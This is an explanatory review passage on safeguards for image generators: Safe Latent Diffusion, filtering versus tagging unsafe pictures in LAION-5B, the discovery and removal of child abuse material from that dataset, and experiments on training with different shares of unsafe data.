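The first row comes from *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), whose method blends the picture the user asked for with one made from a safe description. Its lead over SLD is under one percentage point. The method has to know which kind of harm a prompt involves, and in these tests it had the advantage of taking that from I2P's labels instead of its own detector. Vice and colleagues also took many of their figures from earlier papers, which may be why their starting rate is so much higher than the original 39%.

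SLD did much better in this comparison than methods that edit the model's weights to remove a concept, which left between 27% and 33% of pictures unsafe. Such editing can also damage related concepts. After one method removed violence, a request for a chef slicing meat produced a picture with neither the knife nor the meat. SLD does not change the weights, so the model works exactly as before once an operator turns it off.

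In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rewrite risky prompts before they reach the image generator. Their system, VALOR, is only slightly safer than maximum SLD on sexual prompts, but its advantage in picture quality is much larger. On everyday captions, the FID was 17.04 without any defence, 15.89 with VALOR and 29.74 with maximum SLD. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, SLD also clearly reduced quality, raising the FID from 25.04 to 36.47. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that SLD has no adverse effect on quality.

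SLD's least favourable result is on CoPro, where it removed only about a quarter of the unsafe pictures, compared with two thirds for the strong setting on I2P. SAFREE, a newer method that removes unsafe meaning from the prompt's embedding, reached 15.3% on the same test, and 8.8% with the add-on. SLD is also considerably less effective against deliberate attempts to get round it than against ordinary prompts.

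Newer image generators can spell, so they can put offensive writing inside a picture, a harm that the 2022 tests could hardly measure. Schramowski and colleagues had tried toxic sentences as prompts before they built I2P, but Stable Diffusion mostly drew random letters. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) found that all the leading models they tested would put slurs and insults into pictures, and they released ToxicBench to measure this. It contains 437 offensive words, each paired with a harmless alternative, according to *Memes Without Hate Speech* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from CISPA, the German research centre where Kumar works.

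Kumar and colleagues name SLD among the approaches that fail on this kind of text, but they did not test it, because they wanted methods that make the model itself safe to release and SLD acts only while the model is running. The three methods they tested either failed to suppress the offensive words reliably or garbled harmless writing as well. Their experiments do not show whether SLD, with a suitable list, could keep a slur off a sign without garbling the other words.

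## Open release and what belongs in the training data

SLD leaves a model's training data unchanged, so it still matters what the data contains and who can inspect it. Outsiders could examine the images Stable Diffusion learned from because LAION had published the list.

### The case for an open dataset

The LAION team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected pictures that had a description in the page's code. The team used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its description and discarded about 90% of some 50 billion pictures. That left 5.85 billion links with captions. The pictures stayed on the web, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download them.

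In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) argue that closed training data makes it very hard or even impossible to investigate a model properly. Outsiders who see only a model's output can count its offensive pictures but can't trace what caused them. With access to the data, Schramowski and his colleagues could link the nudity in their "Japanese body" pictures to similar pictures in the training set.

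The passages on ethical and social questions, which Schramowski helped write, are the nearest thing to his own published case for open data.

This is a case for open research, but it does not show that releasing a deployed model openly makes it safer, because finding a fault is different from stopping people from exploiting it. Schuhmann and colleagues did not compare the safety of open and closed releases. They recommended the dataset for academic research only, and wrote that building a production model with it as it stood would be "neither safe nor responsible".

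This advice was not binding. LAION released its list under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that permits commercial use. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was one of the project's two sponsors, and the paper cites Stable Diffusion as evidence that the dataset is useful.

### Tagging instead of removing

The team tried to filter out illegal pictures but kept offensive ones and tagged them. One classifier tagged about 3% of the dataset as pornographic or sexualised. Schramowski's Q16 covered other offensive content, such as violence and degradation.

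Q16 is named after question 16 of the datasheet, a standard questionnaire that dataset makers fill in. The question is whether the data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Nobody can answer that by looking through billions of pictures, so Q16 uses CLIP embeddings to flag likely cases. The captions of the flagged pictures then show which topics are common. In the English part of LAION-5B, these included pornography, weapons, murder, slavery and racism. Q16 could also flag Halloween costumes, zombies and comics.

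Schuhmann and colleagues kept the tagged pictures partly so that researchers could study them and build better filters. They also thought the right filter depends on the task and the user's opinions, so they left the choice to whoever trained a model and asked developers to state which tagged pictures they had used. They warned against relying on the tags to produce a truly safe subset. Yet they wrote in an appendix that the tags remove almost all unsafe search results. They said this gave confidence that a model trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe pictures, which was far too optimistic.

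### What outsiders found

Criticism had begun with LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, which Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined in *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* (2021). Schuhmann and colleagues report that the three researchers objected to using CLIP to filter the pairs because it sometimes scored a demeaning caption as a better match for a picture than a harmless one. Such a filter can pass its biases on to the dataset, and a model trained on that dataset may reinforce stereotypes about groups that already face discrimination.

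The LAION team accepted much of this. It improved its tagging in response and cited the critique as a reason to limit the data to academic use. It also pointed out that Birhane and her co-authors had recognised LAION-400M as the only open way to study such models at that scale. But better tags do not resolve the objection to CLIP, because the team still used it to select what went into LAION-5B.

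In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported a more serious problem, many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online harms. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

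Thiel's method required an open dataset. He began with the pictures that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with fingerprints of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. He then used embeddings to find similar pictures and submitted those too. His team never had to view or store the material. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the analysis was possible only because the makers had been transparent about their training data.

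Openness had also spread the material, since anyone who downloaded the full set of pictures could end up with illegal ones. Models trained on the pictures were already in circulation. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of which people had trained further to produce explicit pictures. He thought most of the harm lay in these models, which withdrawing the dataset could not affect. Runway, one of the companies involved, removed version 1.5 from the model-hosting site Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but this did not affect the copies people already had.

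LAION (2023) took its datasets down on 19 December, stressing that they contained only links and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. Thiel responded to the filtering claim in his interview with Hendrix. He said LAION had relied on its own keywords and classifier, when a child safety organisation could have helped it remove every known instance of such content as it built the dataset.

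Open datasets are hard to clean because, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out, no central authority holds the pictures. A public record of the deleted links would also have served as a directory of abuse material. LAION avoided this by deleting the links along with tens of millions of others, so that comparing the old and new versions does not reveal which ones led to illegal pictures.

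LAION (2024) released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It had compared its data with 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and others from Thiel, then removed the 2,236 links that matched, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But the fingerprints cover only material that somebody has already identified, so the comparison can't rule out Thiel's guess that the true number was two to five times what he found.

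LAION still maintains that open datasets are the safest, since anyone can inspect them and report problems. It now asks users to state their affiliation and agree to research use before they download the data, which is a step towards Thiel's position. PetaPixel quoted him as having earlier said that such a collection should have been "confined to a research operation, if anything". He also wants outsiders to be able to audit the training data of closed models, which he suspects have similar problems. Such audits would address much of the LAION team's complaint about secrecy without releasing the data to the public.

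### The argument for keeping unsafe pictures

The disagreement in this debate is over lawful pictures of nudity, violence or hate symbols, since nobody defends keeping illegal material. In their 2022 and 2023 papers, Schramowski and his colleagues argued against removing all of these lawful pictures before training.

One reason not to filter the training data was that a model can avoid a concept only if it has learned it, since SLD relies on the model's response to words such as "cruelty". The other was that norms differ between societies and change over time. A developer who filters the data decides for every later user, whereas SLD lets whoever runs the model choose.

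Their results supported this only in part. In the "body" test, filtering and steering together worked better than either alone, so SLD was still useful on a model whose makers had removed explicit pictures from the training data. But the two versions of Stable Diffusion also had different text encoders, so the test could not show how much of the difference came from the data.

### Training the same model on different data

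In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues ran the missing experiment. They trained an image generator, PRX, several times and changed only the share of unsafe pictures in its training data. PRX has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million pictures, most of them made with FLUX, another image generator. LlavaGuard, an open classifier from the same group, flagged 1.2% of the pictures as unsafe. The team removed the flagged pictures for one version and repeated them for others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%.

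Each finished model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, each meant to draw out one of nine kinds of unsafe content. The table shows the share of pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. The last column gives the overall share after further training on a small set of attractive, harmless pictures.

| Unsafe training pictures | All prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts, after further training |
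|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 32.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off. Raising the unsafe share of the data from zero to 1.2% added four percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. The filtered model was also the safest when measured with three other classifiers, though its rate of unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier. The November 2026 version adds a second training run for three of the models, with almost the same results.

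Filtering the training data made a difference only for adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. Filtering therefore does more to hinder people who seek out unsafe pictures than to protect ordinary users from seeing them by accident, which had been Schramowski's main concern. The split between safe and adversarial prompts does not isolate the many in-between cases in I2P, where prompts sound harmless but lead to offensive pictures.

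The paper calls the increase from 1.2% unsafe training pictures to 20.6% unsafe output a "17-fold amplification". This is misleading, because nine in ten prompts were requests for unsafe content, and the model still produced 16.6% unsafe output when trained without the unsafe pictures.

The share of unsafe pictures in the training data seems to matter more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. But both models trained for the same number of steps, so each unsafe picture was also repeated about eight times as often with the smaller dataset. To test whether repetition explained the rise, the team trained a model with 0.6% unsafe pictures for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe output stayed near 18.4%, which suggests that the share matters more than repetition, although this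 was a single run.

If that holds, removing a given fraction of the unsafe pictures should bring a similar benefit in any dataset of roughly a million pictures or more.

Filtering made little difference to measured image quality. The FID was 28.1 with the filtered data and 27.9 with the original, and images matched their prompts about equally well. But Yousaf and colleagues showed that such measures can miss errors. The test prompts were also captions of everyday photographs, so the test did not measure whether the filtered model had become worse at legitimate but sensitive subjects, such as war or medicine. It is therefore still unclear whether filters remove too much.

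### What filtering leaves behind

Even after the flagged pictures were removed, the rate of unsafe output was 16.6%, which suggests that clean data alone won't solve the problem. One possible cause is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures. The team checked this by training on 769,000 pictures that all four classifiers had passed as safe. The unsafe rate was 13.8%, compared with 15.3% for an equally large set that only LlavaGuard had passed. Stricter filtering helped a little, but most of the unsafe output remained.

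The text encoder accounts for more of it. PRX gets its embeddings from T5-Gemma, a Google language model already trained on web text, which the team left unchanged. Replacing it with CLIP and training again on the filtered data gave 14.7%. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to forget unsafe concepts, gave 9.6%. Developers have to choose the encoder before the main training because swapping it afterwards is difficult.

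The team also looked for a single "unsafe direction" in T5-Gemma's embeddings, much as Schramowski had found a moral direction in BERT. They took the average difference between the embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts and removed it during image generation. The unsafe rate did not fall (16.8%, compared with 15.6% before), so whatever the encoder contributes is not stored along a single direction that a developer could delete.

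These results weaken the claim that a model must be trained on unsafe pictures to learn what to avoid. A model trained without the pictures LlavaGuard had flagged still produced unsafe ones, so it had evidently learned something about the concepts, probably in part through its encoder. Unsafe training pictures had a clear effect on nudity and sexual content but no consistent effect on hate or self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs nudity in its training data to draw it well, while hate depends more on the context in the prompt. They did not test SLD on any of these models, so it remains unknown whether steering works less well after filtering.

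### When users can remove the safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every prompt and every picture. Once it releases the weights, users can run the model themselves and delete those checks. Friedrich and colleagues concede that in open models such defences "can be stripped along with the weights", which leaves measures taken during training as "the more durable lever". Thiel similarly told Hendrix in 2023 that a hosted model is easier to patch than one that has been released.

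The paper's examples are prompt and output filters, but the same applies to SLD. Someone who wants violent or sexual pictures from an open model can switch it off, so it protects only people who want protection, such as a parent or a company building a service for schools.

This changes the advice for developers more than the case for LAION-5B. Leaving unsafe pictures in the training data and steering the model away from them is reasonable when the developer controls how the model runs. For an open-weight model, the developer has good reason to filter the data first and add steering for users who want it. Researchers can still keep the unsafe pictures in a tagged dataset, because the tags let each developer leave them out. *No Safe Dose* recommends combining filtered data, a safer encoder and defences against adversarial prompts.

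"More durable" is a modest claim, because further training still made the models less safe. The team continued training each model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of the four classifiers had judged unsafe. Every model's unsafe rate rose, and the filtered model's went from 16.6% to 25.3%. Its advantage over the model with 1.2% unsafe data shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The safer encoder did not prevent the increase either. In a shorter version of the test, the SafeCLIP model's unsafe rate doubled from 9.2% to 18.6%.

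Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the models became better at producing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. They did not try further training on unsafe pictures, which many users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had done. Filtering makes an open model less harmful at release, but it does not guarantee that the model will stay that way after others train it further.

Felix Friedrich, the first author, is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and releases some of its models with open weights. The company also provided computing resources for the work, alongside hessian.AI and DFKI. It has an interest in how people judge open models, which is relevant to the paper's finding that newer image generators produce more unsafe pictures than older ones, and to its argument that this need not mean weaker safeguards. That interest is less relevant to the training experiments,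 since the code and source datasets are public and others can repeat them.

### Open tools and restricted models

Developers can use LlavaGuard (2025) more readily than any other part of this work. Lukas Helff, Schramowski and their co-authors built it as an open tool for screening both datasets and the pictures a model produces, and *No Safe Dose* uses it for both. It sorts unsafe pictures into nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. Labelling the 8 million pictures took about 370 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor, roughly three times what it took to train one of the models, but a developer has to do it only once.

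Using LlavaGuard to check both the training data and the output has a drawback, because it may miss the same kinds of picture in both. The other classifiers reduce this risk somewhat, but classifiers differ in what they flag as unsafe. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the training pictures, while LlamaGuard-3, an open model from Meta, flagged 12.8% of the same pictures. Schramowski's older argument about differing norms still applies in practice, because a developer who decides to filter has to choose whose definition of unsafe to use.

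The team released its trained models, generated pictures and safety labels only for research, to people who apply for access. Before publication, it also sent other companies its results on their models. LAION had complained that Stanford did not share its findings in advance, and that LAION learned of the abuse material from the press a day before the report came out.
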